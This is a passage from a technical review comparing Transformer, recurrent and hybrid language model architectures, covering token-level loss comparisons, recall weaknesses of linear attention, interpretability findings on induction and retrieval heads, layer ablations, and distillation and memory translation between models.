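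Yandex trained four models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one change at a time to measure how much each part of its new recipe contributed. The first model used the architecture of Qwen3-Next, a GDN hybrid. The average score over four groups of benchmarks rose from 63.0 to 67.0 with new data, to 68.6 with the new architecture and to 69.1 with new training settings. The architecture step added both KDA and Attention Residuals, so the 1.7-point gain is their combined effect. The maths average fell by 0.7 points at that step, although KDA had improved maths in the smaller tests.

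The new data thus contributed more than twice as much as the new architecture. Comparisons between released models, which differ in much more than architecture, also suggest that training data matters more. On the maths benchmarks in Merrill and colleagues' evaluation, Olmo Hybrid scored 55.1 and Olmo 3 scored 54.6 after long-context training. Both had trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid Falcon-H1, trained on 12 trillion tokens, scored 65.7, and the Transformer Qwen3-8B, trained on 36 trillion, scored 67.2. The scores of unmatched models therefore show almost nothing about their token mixers.

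Yandex also found a weakness in held-out loss, the measure that most matched studies rely on. When it ranked training runs to choose a learning rate and batch size, the ranking by loss on held-out training documents agreed with the ranking by benchmark scores only 42% of the time. Loss on text selected to resemble the benchmarks agreed 87% to 94% of the time. Yandex compared training settings, not architectures, but the Olmo results show a similar mismatch. The pretrained hybrid had a lower loss than Olmo 3 but did worse on code and general question answering.

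The Olmicro suite, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, uses the hybrid design at five sizes with one recipe. The models trained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, followed by 200 billion in two later stages. Their average benchmark score rises from 27.4 at 275 million parameters to 56.5 at 2.7 billion, and a line fitted to the four smaller models predicts the score of the largest to within 0.3 points. This regular trend suggests that results from small hybrids carry over to somewhat larger ones.

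The largest Olmicro model scores about the same as SmolLM3 3B (56.7) after less than half as many training tokens (5.27 trillion against 11.2 trillion). Their data and recipes differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the hybrid layers. Ai2 released the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, so other researchers could train a Transformer on the same recipe and compare the two with modest compute. The smallest model takes about a day to train on one machine with eight GPUs.

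## Which tokens each architecture predicts better

Olmo Hybrid's average loss is 0.03 lower than Olmo 3's, which could come from a small gain on every token or a large gain on a few. To find out which, Li and Merrill ran both 7B models on the same texts and compared their losses on each token.

### The loss gap at each token

They used books, news, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, along with Python, HTML and LaTeX files, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. For the token at position *i*, the loss gap is

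$$\Delta_i = \ell_i^{\text{Transformer}} - \ell_i^{\text{hybrid}} = \ln\frac{p_i^{\text{hybrid}}}{p_i^{\text{Transformer}}}$$

A positive gap means that the hybrid gave the actual next token more probability than the Transformer did. For example, if the next word is "kitchen" and the Transformer gives it 25% and the hybrid 26%, their losses are 1.386 and 1.347 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), so the gap is 0.039 nats. A gap of 0.04 nats always means that the hybrid's probability is about 4% higher relative to the Transformer's, however likely the token was.

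The hybrid predicted most kinds of token better, by amounts that varied with the kind. Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and function words are grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Open-class tokens belong to categories that keep gaining new members, such as nouns or variable names.

| Tokens | Average gap, nats | Extra probability from the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.0317 | 3.2% |
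| Content words in prose | 0.0384 | 3.9% |
| Function words in prose | 0.0238 | 2.4% |
| Ten open-class categories, without repeated phrases | 0.0646 | 6.7% |
| Last token of a repeated five-token phrase | 0.0025 | 0.3% |

The hybrid also gained more on opening brackets and tags than on the matching closing ones. The difference was 0.077 nats in news, 0.064 in LaTeX and 0.010 in HTML. It was positive in all seven types of text, though in books the uncertainty was too large to rule out zero.

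Content words are usually rarer and harder to predict than function words, and that alone could produce a larger gap. Li and Merrill therefore fitted a regression to 62 million tokens that accounts for the type of text, the token's position, frequency and difficulty, the distance to its previous appearance, and whether it completes a repeated phrase. With these controls, the difference in the gap between content and function words fell by about three quarters, from 0.0146 to 0.0035 nats. The regression explains only 0.2% of the variation in the gap from token to token, so a token's category is almost useless for predicting which model will do better on it, even though the averages differ reliably.

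### Three probes

Natural text mixes many influences, so Li and Merrill also wrote passages from fixed templates. In each, the model needs information that appeared 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens earlier.

- The pronoun probe introduces two people of different genders and roles, such as a male doctor and a female lawyer. It later mentions one of the roles, and the model has to prefer "he" or "she". The hybrid favoured the correct pronoun by a larger margin and was usually more accurate.
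- The entity probe gives two people of the same gender different attributes, then mentions one attribute and asks for the name. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the Transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances.
- The closure probe opens a bracket or tag, adds filler and measures the loss on the closing token. The Transformer had the lower loss at every distance.

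Distance alone can't explain these results, because all three probes use the same distances. Olmo 3's sliding windows can't explain them either, because the windows are longer than any of these distances.

Li and Merrill describe the pronoun and entity probes as tests of reading out a state. But nothing in these passages changes after it is introduced, so a model could solve the entity probe with a single lookup, which attention should do well. The results show that the hybrid is better at connecting people with their descriptions, but not that it is better at following changes. Scoring below chance means that the Transformer systematically preferred the wrong name, perhaps because of a shortcut such as choosing the one mentioned last.

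### Models without attention

Li and Merrill compared a Transformer, a hybrid and a pure GDN model, each with about 1 billion parameters and all trained on the same data. They added the pure GDN model because the Transformer and the hybrid both have attention, so comparing only those two can't show what attention contributes to the hybrid. For each model, they calculated the loss over all tokens, over open-class tokens that do not complete a repeated phrase, and over tokens that complete a repeated five-token phrase.

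Over all tokens, the pure GDN model and the Transformer had about the same loss, especially late in training, but their filtered losses differed. On the open-class tokens, the hybrid had the lowest loss, followed by the pure GDN model and then the Transformer. On repeated phrases, the pure GDN model was 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse than both models with attention. The hybrid's largest lead over the Transformer was about 0.12 nats on the open-class tokens, compared with 0.06 over all tokens.

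The filter favours the hybrid partly because Li and Merrill chose the ten open-class categories on which the final 7B hybrid led most. However, the filtered gap was also larger than the overall gap at all 29 earlier 7B checkpoints they compared, which they did not use to choose the categories.

They repeated the analysis of natural text on Nvidia's 8B Transformer and Mamba-2 hybrid. The hybrid's advantage was again larger on content words than on function words, by 0.0102 nats before the controls and 0.0015 after. It was again larger on opening brackets in all seven types of text, though the difference was statistically clear in only four. It shrank from 0.0251 nats on single repeated tokens to 0.0004 on repeated phrases of 16 tokens. The two models also differ in normalisation, position encoding and other details, so recurrence may not be the only cause.

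### Does recurrence track the state of a document?

Li and Merrill suggest that attention is already enough to copy a phrase or close a bracket, so recurrent layers have little to add there. Content (open-class) words depend more on what has happened in the text. If Mary has just picked up a book in a story, words about reading become more likely. Recurrent layers might help by tracking the current state of people and objects. Li and Merrill call this explanation speculative and say they do not know why GDN helps on these words.

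The evidence for the part about attention is much stronger than for the part about recurrence, which has several competing explanations. Removing attention made copying worse in the 1B models, and the pure recurrent models discussed below have the same weakness.

One possible explanation for the larger gains on content words is that they leave more room for improvement. Li and Merrill make a similar point. If a model knows which category the next token belongs to, the extra loss from not knowing more is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates. That is 1.1 nats for three kinds of closing bracket and 9.9 nats for 20,000 nouns. Any better model could therefore gain most on nouns, whether or not it tracks anything. Comparing a Transformer with a slightly better Transformer would test this. If the better one also gained most on content words and least on closing brackets, the pattern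 would not be specific to recurrence.

Category size does not fully explain the hybrid model's gains, though. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, reports a large gain on "there" in phrases such as "there is". This category contains essentially one word, so the gain must come from better predicting when that word comes next.

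Olmo Hybrid's improved data mixture could also have helped it predict content words. This explanation is weaker because the 1B models showed the same pattern when trained on the same data. However, the nominally 1B hybrid has about 16% more parameters than the Transformer.

Another possibility is that recurrent layers carry information from further back. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) compared a recurrent model with a Transformer-XL, an earlier Transformer with a limited memory, token by token on five books. In the examples it gives, the recurrent model's largest gains were almost all on names of characters and places that had last appeared beyond the Transformer-XL's reach. Recalling these names does not require tracking changes. Olmo 3 can attend further back through its full-attention layers, so this explanation fits it less well.

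The Nvidia results also count against a strict version of the state-tracking explanation. In theory, Mamba-2 is no better than a Transformer at tracking a long series of swaps, yet the Mamba-2 hybrid gained on the same kinds of token. Likewise, removing the negative eigenvalues that GDN needs to track swaps exactly did not consistently make hybrids worse. Recurrent layers may still track a document's state approximately, which would not require exact swaps, but these loss comparisons cannot confirm it.

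### Recall in pure recurrent models

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) first traced the gap between attention and the attention-free models of the time to particular tokens. It examined word pairs that recur in a text but are rare in the training data, such as a person's first name and surname. When the first name reappears, a model can predict the surname by looking back at the earlier pair. Tokens that completed such a pair made up 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the average gap. On these tokens, a Transformer with 70 million parameters beat Hyena, an attention-free model with 1.4 billion.

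Newer recurrent layers have the same weakness, but it affects their average loss much less. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained models of about 340 million parameters that differed only in their token mixer. The table shows how many nats higher their loss was than softmax attention's.

| Tokens | Share of text | DeltaNet | GDN | Kimi Delta Attention |
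|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second token of a repeated rare pair | 1.7% | +0.18 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| All other tokens | 98.3% | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

For Kimi Delta Attention, the repeated pairs add only 0.017 × 0.12, or 0.002 nats, to the average loss. Its advantage on the other tokens is about ten times as large, so its overall loss is lower despite its poorer recall.

The recurrent models do worst compared with softmax attention when a text repeats a pair of tokens from much earlier. When a rare token reappeared at least 512 tokens later, after the same preceding token, their loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher, so softmax attention gave the right token about 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability. When the preceding token was different, their loss was only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher.

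The same happened with questions. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a document with a different one and counted how often a model gave the replacement. When asked the original question, the model with softmax attention gave the replacement 16.4% of the time and the one with Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the rates rose to 73.8% and 60.3%.

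Given a 2,048-token passage twice, the pretrained DeltaNet language model correctly predicted 56% of the tokens in the repetition, against 95.4% for softmax attention. A lack of state capacity does not seem to be the main cause. A single DeltaNet layer with the same state size as a layer in the language model learned to retrieve 3,442 of 4,096 associations when trained only on that task. After further training on copying, the language model reached 99.8% on passages twice as long, although its accuracy on ordinary text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

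Lindqvist and Orvieto then tried a milder change to training. For the last fifth of pretraining, they repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave extra weight to tokens that were easier to predict with a long context. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 points on average, while ordinary prediction got slightly worse. On distant repeated pairs, all four recurrent models caught up with normally trained softmax attention. This shows that part of the recall gap comes from training on ordinary text, not from the size of the state. Softmax attention also improves with the new training, however, so the architectures may still differ when trained the same way.

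*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models of up to 834 million parameters. On repeated rare pairs, softmax attention did well even at long distances, while GDN became much worse as the distance grew. In the group with the longest distances, the earlier occurrence lowered GDN's loss by only 0.7 nats, compared with 2.1 for the paper's attention variant, which looks up the latest exactly matching key. GDN also failed to recover a seven-digit number from long stretches of repeated filler, although storing one number takes very little state.

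### Shared errors and human reading

These differences are small compared with what the models have in common. The gap between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid is only about 1.5% of their average loss, but models with similar average losses could still make different mistakes.

Language models in general make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On another leaderboard the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Sharing what the study calls a base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points, but this variable distinguishes model families, not attention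 from recurrence.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They add, based on a preliminary analysis, that alternative architectures such as Mamba may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse. This is only weak evidence that attention and recurrence lead to the same errors.

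Researchers also compare architectures by how well a model's loss on each word, called surprisal, predicts human reading times and the strength of the N400, a brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. People take longer to read unexpected words, and these words produce a stronger N400. *Human Sentence Processing* (2020) compared Transformers with older recurrent networks this way, and most studies from that period found Transformers better at predicting the N400.

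That advantage disappeared with newer recurrent models. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared Pythia, a family of Transformers, with the recurrent families RWKV-4 and Mamba. All were trained on the same collection of text and ranged from about 130 million to 3 billion parameters. The best-fitting model was recurrent on all six N400 datasets. Results on reading times were mixed, with Pythia ahead on two eye-tracking datasets. Differences between architectures were usually much smaller than differences between sizes of the same architecture. With only 14 models, the study could easily have missed small effects.

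Mamba also has a step size Δ, which Transformers lack, that sets how far each token changes the state. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, found that Δ in the best layer of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba explained 22% of the variation in reading times for a set of stories. Surprisal from GPT-2, a Transformer, explained 21%. The two measures overlap heavily with each other and with simpler ones such as word length. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba, adding Δ to a prediction that already used the other measures raised the explained share only from about 53% to 54%.

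## What is found inside trained models, and whether one architecture converts into another

Two models with almost the same loss can compute their predictions differently. To find out whether they do, researchers look inside trained models and alter or delete parts to see how the output changes. They also try to convert models from one architecture to another. If a trained Transformer can be converted into a recurrent model with little further training, the two architectures can carry out much of the same computation.

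### Induction heads and their counterparts in Mamba

The best-known mechanism inside Transformers is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, the head makes "Potter" more likely as the next token.

This takes two attention layers. In the first, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it, so the vector at "Potter" also records that "Harry" came before. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Harry" uses that record to find "Potter" and copy it forward. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) recounts that Transformers with at least two layers form these heads during training. When they do, the training loss drops noticeably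 and in-context learning suddenly improves.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) looked for a counterpart in an early Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. The researchers gave the model texts of the form A B … A, where the right continuation is B. They also ran it on a text with a different token in place of B, and copied single internal quantities from this second run into the first. If the model then gives B a much lower score, the copied quantity carried the information about B. Copying the state of layer 17 had the largest effect, copying the state of layer 20 had a weaker one, and most other layers hardly mattered.

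The information about A and B entered the state of layer 17 one token late, at the token after B. Every Mamba layer has a short convolution before its recurrence, which mixes each token with the three before it. At the token after B, the convolution can therefore combine A and B and write the pair into the state, from which it is retrieved when A appears again. Mamba does the pairing and the lookup in one layer, while a Transformer needs two. Wang and colleagues do not know why the write happens a token late.

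Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind *Zoology*) compared more architectures in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small networks on associative recall, where the input is a list of 32 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys. For example, the answer to "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3.

To find where a network joins key and value, they replaced the relevant key in the list with a wrong one, which ruined the answer. They then restored the original vector at one position in the input to the second layer. If restoring it at the value (the 3) repairs the answer, the first layer must have stored the key there, as induction requires. If restoring it at the final C repairs the answer, the first layer had already completed the lookup. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for networks with vectors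 of 256 numbers. The Based model alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

| Network | Intact | Wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Softmax attention and Based use two-layer induction, while Mamba and DeltaNet do the whole task in the first layer. Further interventions inside Mamba matched what Wang and colleagues had found in a pretrained model. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that learned the task, the convolution moved the key's information to the token after the pair. When Arora and colleagues shortened the convolution to cover only the current token, Mamba failed at the task.

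The mechanism also depends on the task. In a second task, the pairs come from a randomly generated grammar, so a key and its value need not be adjacent. Mamba learned this task even without its convolution, reaching 93.4%, and in that case it used two-layer induction, as attention does. The recurrence therefore does not determine which solution a network learns, since removing the convolution, a small component, was enough to change it.

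### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Small networks trained on a single task may not resemble language models. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied pretrained models instead. They began with the observation that recurrent models matched Transformers on many tests of knowledge but lagged on MMLU. Each MMLU question has four options and must be answered with a letter, so the model has to identify the correct option and also find the letter in front of it.

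Bick and colleagues deleted layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer from Meta, until its MMLU score collapsed. The smallest version that still worked had 18 of the original 32 layers. It scored 66% on MMLU but only 39% on knowledge tests that score the full text of each answer. In its last two layers, two attention heads were enough to keep the MMLU score:

- The gather head collects the tokens of each option into the line break at the end of that option.
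- The aggregate head works at the position where the answer is due. It weighs the four line breaks and draws mostly on the one that belongs to the right option.

Without either head, accuracy fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The full 32-layer model depends less on these heads. When it had to look up a value in a list of 20 pairs, it scored 85.6% intact, 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

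Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in two recurrent models, the Mamba-based Falcon-Mamba-7B and the Mamba-2-based Llamba-8B. They used the weights that a recurrent layer implicitly gives to earlier tokens in place of attention weights. They restricted the gather heads to the tokens of one option and the aggregate heads to the last token of each option. Each model kept its MMLU score with only these connections left in the final two layers. Falcon-Mamba is the better evidence, because Llamba was converted from Llama-3.1-8B and has its heads in the same two layers as the original.

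The recurrent versions of these heads are weaker. The shortened Llama reached 98% of its score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%. The recurrent heads' weights are smoother and spread onto neighbouring tokens, as one would expect without the softmax.

These heads also matter outside MMLU. Removing 20 of them from the full Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 27.3 to 9.4 and its MMLU score from 68.1 to 38.1, but its knowledge score fell only from 68.5 to 64.8. Multiple-choice results, including those on which Olmo Hybrid led Olmo 3, may therefore partly measure how well a model looks up the right option.

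Bick and colleagues conclude that Transformers and recurrent models share one mechanism, while Arora and colleagues conclude that they differ. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study's use of networks with at most three layers, trained on artificial tasks. The findings are also compatible in substance, because in both studies a model first combines neighbouring tokens into one vector and later looks that vector up. The architectures differ in which component combines the tokens (a convolution or an attention head) and in how sharply they can look up the result.

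### Who does what in a hybrid

A hybrid has both attention and recurrent layers, so training determines which kind looks up information. In Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, Bick and colleagues disabled the aggregating step in nine attention heads and left the recurrent layers unchanged. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70%.

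Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found an even sharper split between the roles of attention and recurrent layers in RecurrentGemma and Jamba. With attention removed, both models failed every retrieval test, and better prompts did not enable the recurrent layers to do the retrieval instead. Keeping 15% of the attention heads preserved near-perfect retrieval and 84% of the MMLU score.

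The recurrent layers still contribute to a lookup. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traces retrieval in hybrids and concludes that linear attention builds the query that softmax attention then uses for the lookup. This holds for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, although larger models build the query across several blocks. Selective copying also needed the recurrent layer to come before softmax attention, and models can evidently learn to use this order from ordinary text, without a task designed to require it.

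*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a hybrid on chains of reasoning can break its long-range recall. To repair this, the paper's method finds the attention layers that matter most for retrieval and restores their weights.

### Removing one kind of layer

A cruder test removes every layer of one kind and measures how much worse the model performs. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports this test on two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and six full-attention layers. Each of Falcon-H1-0.5B's 36 blocks runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side and adds their outputs. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens.

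| Model | Intact | Recurrent part removed | Attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 268,337 (35,200 times) | 625 (82 times) |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 295 (53 times) | 17.7 (3.2 times) |

The Qwen figures make recurrence look more important than it is. Removing a layer from Qwen also removes its feed-forward network, and the test removed 18 recurrent layers but only six attention layers. Borobia and colleagues ran controls that removed randomly chosen layers. Removing 18 random layers did more harm than removing the 18 recurrent ones, with an average perplexity of about 1.7 million. In four of the five controls that removed six random layers, perplexity averaged 350, somewhat better than when the six attention layers were removed. The fifth control removed the first layer, which is recurrent, and perplexity reached 204,370. Much of the damage in Qwen therefore depends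 on how many layers are removed and whether the first is among them.

Falcon-H1 allows a cleaner comparison because Borobia and colleagues could turn off one path in each block and leave the other path and the feed-forward network in place. The loss rose by 3.96 nats without Mamba-2 and by 1.15 nats without attention, so next-token prediction in this model relies more on the recurrent Mamba-2 path. On MMLU, removing either path did about the same harm, lowering the score from 57% to 22% or 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

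A component's position in the stack mattered as much as its type. Removing Mamba-2 from the first third of Falcon-H1 lowered the MMLU score to 26%, while removing it from the last third lowered the score only to 54%. Maths was the exception, as removing attention from the middle third lowered the GSM8K score to zero.

Deleting a trained part shows what the finished model relies on, but not how well a model trained without that part would do. Models with only recurrent layers reach a good average loss when trained that way from the start. The prompts were also short, so the test gives little evidence about long texts.

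### Shared features and shared tools

Mechanisms such as induction are a small part of what a model computes. Wang and colleagues also compared the residual streams of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M more broadly. Pythia-160M is a Transformer with the same tokeniser and training text as Mamba-130M. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each dictionary had 24,576 entries, called features. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a plural noun" or "a closing quotation mark".

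For every feature in Pythia, they searched Mamba for the feature whose strength rose and fell most similarly over a million tokens. The average correlation of the best match was 0.74. Two controls show how much similarity to expect:

| Compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of a second Pythia, trained from another random start | 0.76 |
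| A second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Switching from attention to Mamba therefore changed the features barely more than changing the random seed did. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no correspondence. Matching features were at about the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 5 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one near layer 10 of Mamba's 24. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV and reached the same conclusion.

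The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, letter or punctuation mark. Correlations for more complex features were usually between 0.3 and 0.8. An autoencoder also finds only some of a model's features, and the ones it misses may be the ones that differ between models.

This similarity is weak evidence of a shared inductive bias, because the shared training text can explain it, as it can for the number vectors that Fu and colleagues compared. Any good predictor of English needs to represent plural nouns and closing quotation marks. The correlations do show that the token mixer has little influence on which common features a small model learns.

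Some of the same tools work on both transformers and their alternatives. Autoencoders work on the residual stream, which both have, and copying internal quantities between runs works on any network. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau used such copying in 2024 to locate and edit facts in Mamba. Tools that rely on attention weights need more adaptation, because Gated DeltaNet may erase part of what one token added to the state before a later token reads it. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for scoring how much each input token contributed to an output, therefore passes credit backward from each state to the previous state and to the key, value and gates of each update.

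### Distilling a Transformer into Mamba

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a trained teacher. Doing this across architectures is difficult. When Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, distilled a Transformer directly into an ordinary Mamba model, the result had a perplexity above 100, against 13.86 for the teacher. They then used linear attention as an intermediate step, which brought the perplexity down to 14.01. The work comes from Apple, and the teacher was Pythia-1B. Their recipe has two stages:

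1. **Softmax to linear attention.** In place of the infinitely long feature map that an exact softmax would need, the recipe uses a small learned network that transforms queries and keys. All other weights come from the teacher and stay fixed, while the small network learns to make the output of each layer point in the same direction as the teacher's. This stage uses 1 billion tokens.
2. **Linear attention to Mamba-2.** Linear attention is Mamba-2 with a decay factor of 1, so the learned queries, keys and values fit directly into a Mamba-2 layer. The short convolution and the gate on the layer's output start at settings where they do nothing. The new model therefore begins by computing what the linear-attention model computed. It then trains on ordinary next-token prediction for 9 billion tokens, in which the decay, the convolution and the gate can change.

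The run used 10 billion tokens in total, about 3% of the number used to train the teacher, and took about 33 hours on one machine with eight A100 accelerators. (These figures replace those in an earlier version of the paper, in which an error kept the decay from training properly.) The table compares the result with versions that leave out part of the recipe. All columns except perplexity give accuracy in percent.

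| Model | Perplexity | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | BoolQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, the teacher | 13.86 | 42.07 | 47.16 | 60.82 | 27.05 |
| Mamba-2 student, both stages | 14.01 | 32.74 | 42.38 | 55.38 | 27.22 |
| Linear attention without the Mamba-2 parts | 14.89 | 30.60 | 40.79 | 54.80 | 26.45 |
| Second stage only | 15.74 | 25.54 | 39.05 | 56.51 | 25.94 |

The student's loss is only about 0.011 nats higher than the teacher's. This may understate the difference, because the student had just trained on OpenWebText, the source of the test text, and the teacher had no such extra training. The benchmark gaps are larger, and the widest is on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage. In about 80% of the passages, that word appears earlier in the text, so recalling earlier text helps. Moudgil and colleagues attribute the gap to the linearisation of attention.

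The student also needs a large state of 32 MiB per text, as much as the teacher's KV cache for about 256 tokens. The student uses less memory on longer texts, and at 16,000 tokens one accelerator could generate 8.5 times as many tokens per second with the student as with the teacher.

A successful conversion shows that some setting of the recurrent model's weights predicts ordinary text almost as well as the Transformer does. It does not show that training from random weights would find such a setting, because the student started with the teacher's feed-forward layers, embeddings, queries, keys and values. The direct attempt had a perplexity above 100, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the starting point.

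### What other conversions lose

Most other methods follow a similar order. Those from 2024 to 2026, including MOHAWK, LoLCATs, RADLADS and HALO, usually match the outputs of the new layers to those of the old ones and then match the final predictions.

Converted models again lose mostly recall. In the comparison by Bick and colleagues, Llamba-8B, which MOHAWK produced from Llama-3.1-8B, scored 69.1 on knowledge tests, against 68.5 for Llama. On SWDE, which tests the extraction of facts from web pages, Llamba scored 20.0 and Llama 90.8. Llama had been instruction-tuned, which may explain part of the difference.

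In another experiment, Bick and colleagues trained each Mamba-2 layer separately to reproduce one layer of Llama, then assembled the layers into a model. It scored 64% on knowledge tests, against Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. They then put the original attention layers back one at a time. Most of these changes made no difference or did harm, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%. Restoring only one head in that layer gave 44%, and adding a second gave 50%. The recurrent layers could therefore imitate most of what the Transformer does, but not the work of a few attention heads.

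This suggests converting everything except those heads. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) ranks the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much removing each one hurts retrieval, keeps the top 20 and converts the other 492 into recurrent heads. In the finished hybrid, only five of the 492 converted heads were similarly important for retrieval.

A converted model can score well without relying much on its recurrent layers. As Borobia and colleagues note, Benfeghoul and colleagues found in 2025 that some converted hybrids largely bypass their linear-attention part and rely on the sliding-window attention beside it. By contrast, removing either kind of layer from Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1, which were trained as hybrids from the start, seriously damaged both models.

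### Translating one model's memory into another's

Conversion changes a model's weights, but Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, left two trained models unchanged and converted only their memory. The practical aim is to let a second model take over a conversation without reading it from the start. The experiment also tests how similarly two models store the same text.

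The hardest conversion tested was from Kimi-VL, which has attention in all 27 layers, to Kimi-Linear, which has seven attention layers and 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). The attention layers of both models store one compressed vector of 576 numbers per token. For each attention layer of Kimi-Linear, a linear map turns the vectors from one or more Kimi-VL layers into the vectors Kimi-Linear would have stored.

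A KDA layer does not store a separate vector for each token, so the translator has to build the layer's state. It predicts the input the layer would have received at each token, then runs Kimi-Linear's own update rule over these predictions. Kvedaras and Rasymas trained the maps until Kimi-Linear's predictions with the translated memory were close to its predictions with its own memory. The KDA states were necessary, since leaving them empty raised the divergence between the two sets of predictions from 0.082 to 0.344.

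The translated memory kept the general content of a text but lost exact details. In one test, the model had to repeat a six-digit access code contained in a text. With texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, Kimi-Linear gave the exact code in nine of 100 cases, although it got about 60% of the digits right. The translation preserved where the code was, but a linear map blurs the difference between similar tokens.

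The solution was to recover the tokens themselves. The vector that Kimi-VL stores in its first layer depends only on the token at that position. The translator identifies the token by comparing this vector with a table of all 163,840 vocabulary entries, then gives the maps Kimi-Linear's own vector for that token as an extra input. Recall rose from 0.09 to 0.99. With texts of 64,000 tokens, the number of codes recalled rose from zero to ten out of 12. Accuracy on reading comprehension and science questions hardly changed, which confirms that these tasks had not needed exact tokens.

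The 0.99 therefore doesn't measure how alike the two memories are, because a translator that knows every token is in effect giving Kimi-Linear a fast second reading of the text. The 0.09 is a better guide to similarity, and it means that linear maps carry the gist of one model's memory into the other's but not the exact words. Even with the token identities, Kimi-Linear scored five points lower on science questions and 7.5 points lower on maths than it did with its own memory.

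Converting in the opposite direction was easier. One linear map per layer could rebuild the memory of all 27 layers of Kimi-VL from the seven attention layers of Kimi-Linear and the list of tokens. Kimi-VL then recalled all 100 codes, and adding the final KDA states did not measurably help.

Kvedaras and Rasymas copied the Gated DeltaNet states of Qwen3.5-27B unchanged into Qwen3.8-27B, another hybrid whose states have the same shape, and translated only the attention caches. Qwen3.8 then recalled every code and did about as well on comprehension questions as with its own memory (0.760 against 0.766). Qwen3.5 begins 32% of its answers to those questions with a space. Qwen3.8 normally never does, but it did so in 28% of cases after a version of the translation that copied the states.

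Nothing would lead independently trained networks to arrange their states in the same way, so Qwen3.8 probably inherited weights from Qwen3.5. If so, the result shows how stable a state's format is during further training, but provides little evidence about recurrent models in general. In *LatentPort* (2026), Villani passed the memory of a hybrid with 4 billion parameters to one with 9 billion. The larger model's loss was 0.948 nats per token lower with the right memory than with a shuffled one. The shuffling affected the whole memory, including the attention cache, so the recurrent states may account for only part of the gain.

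## What AI developers have built and abandoned

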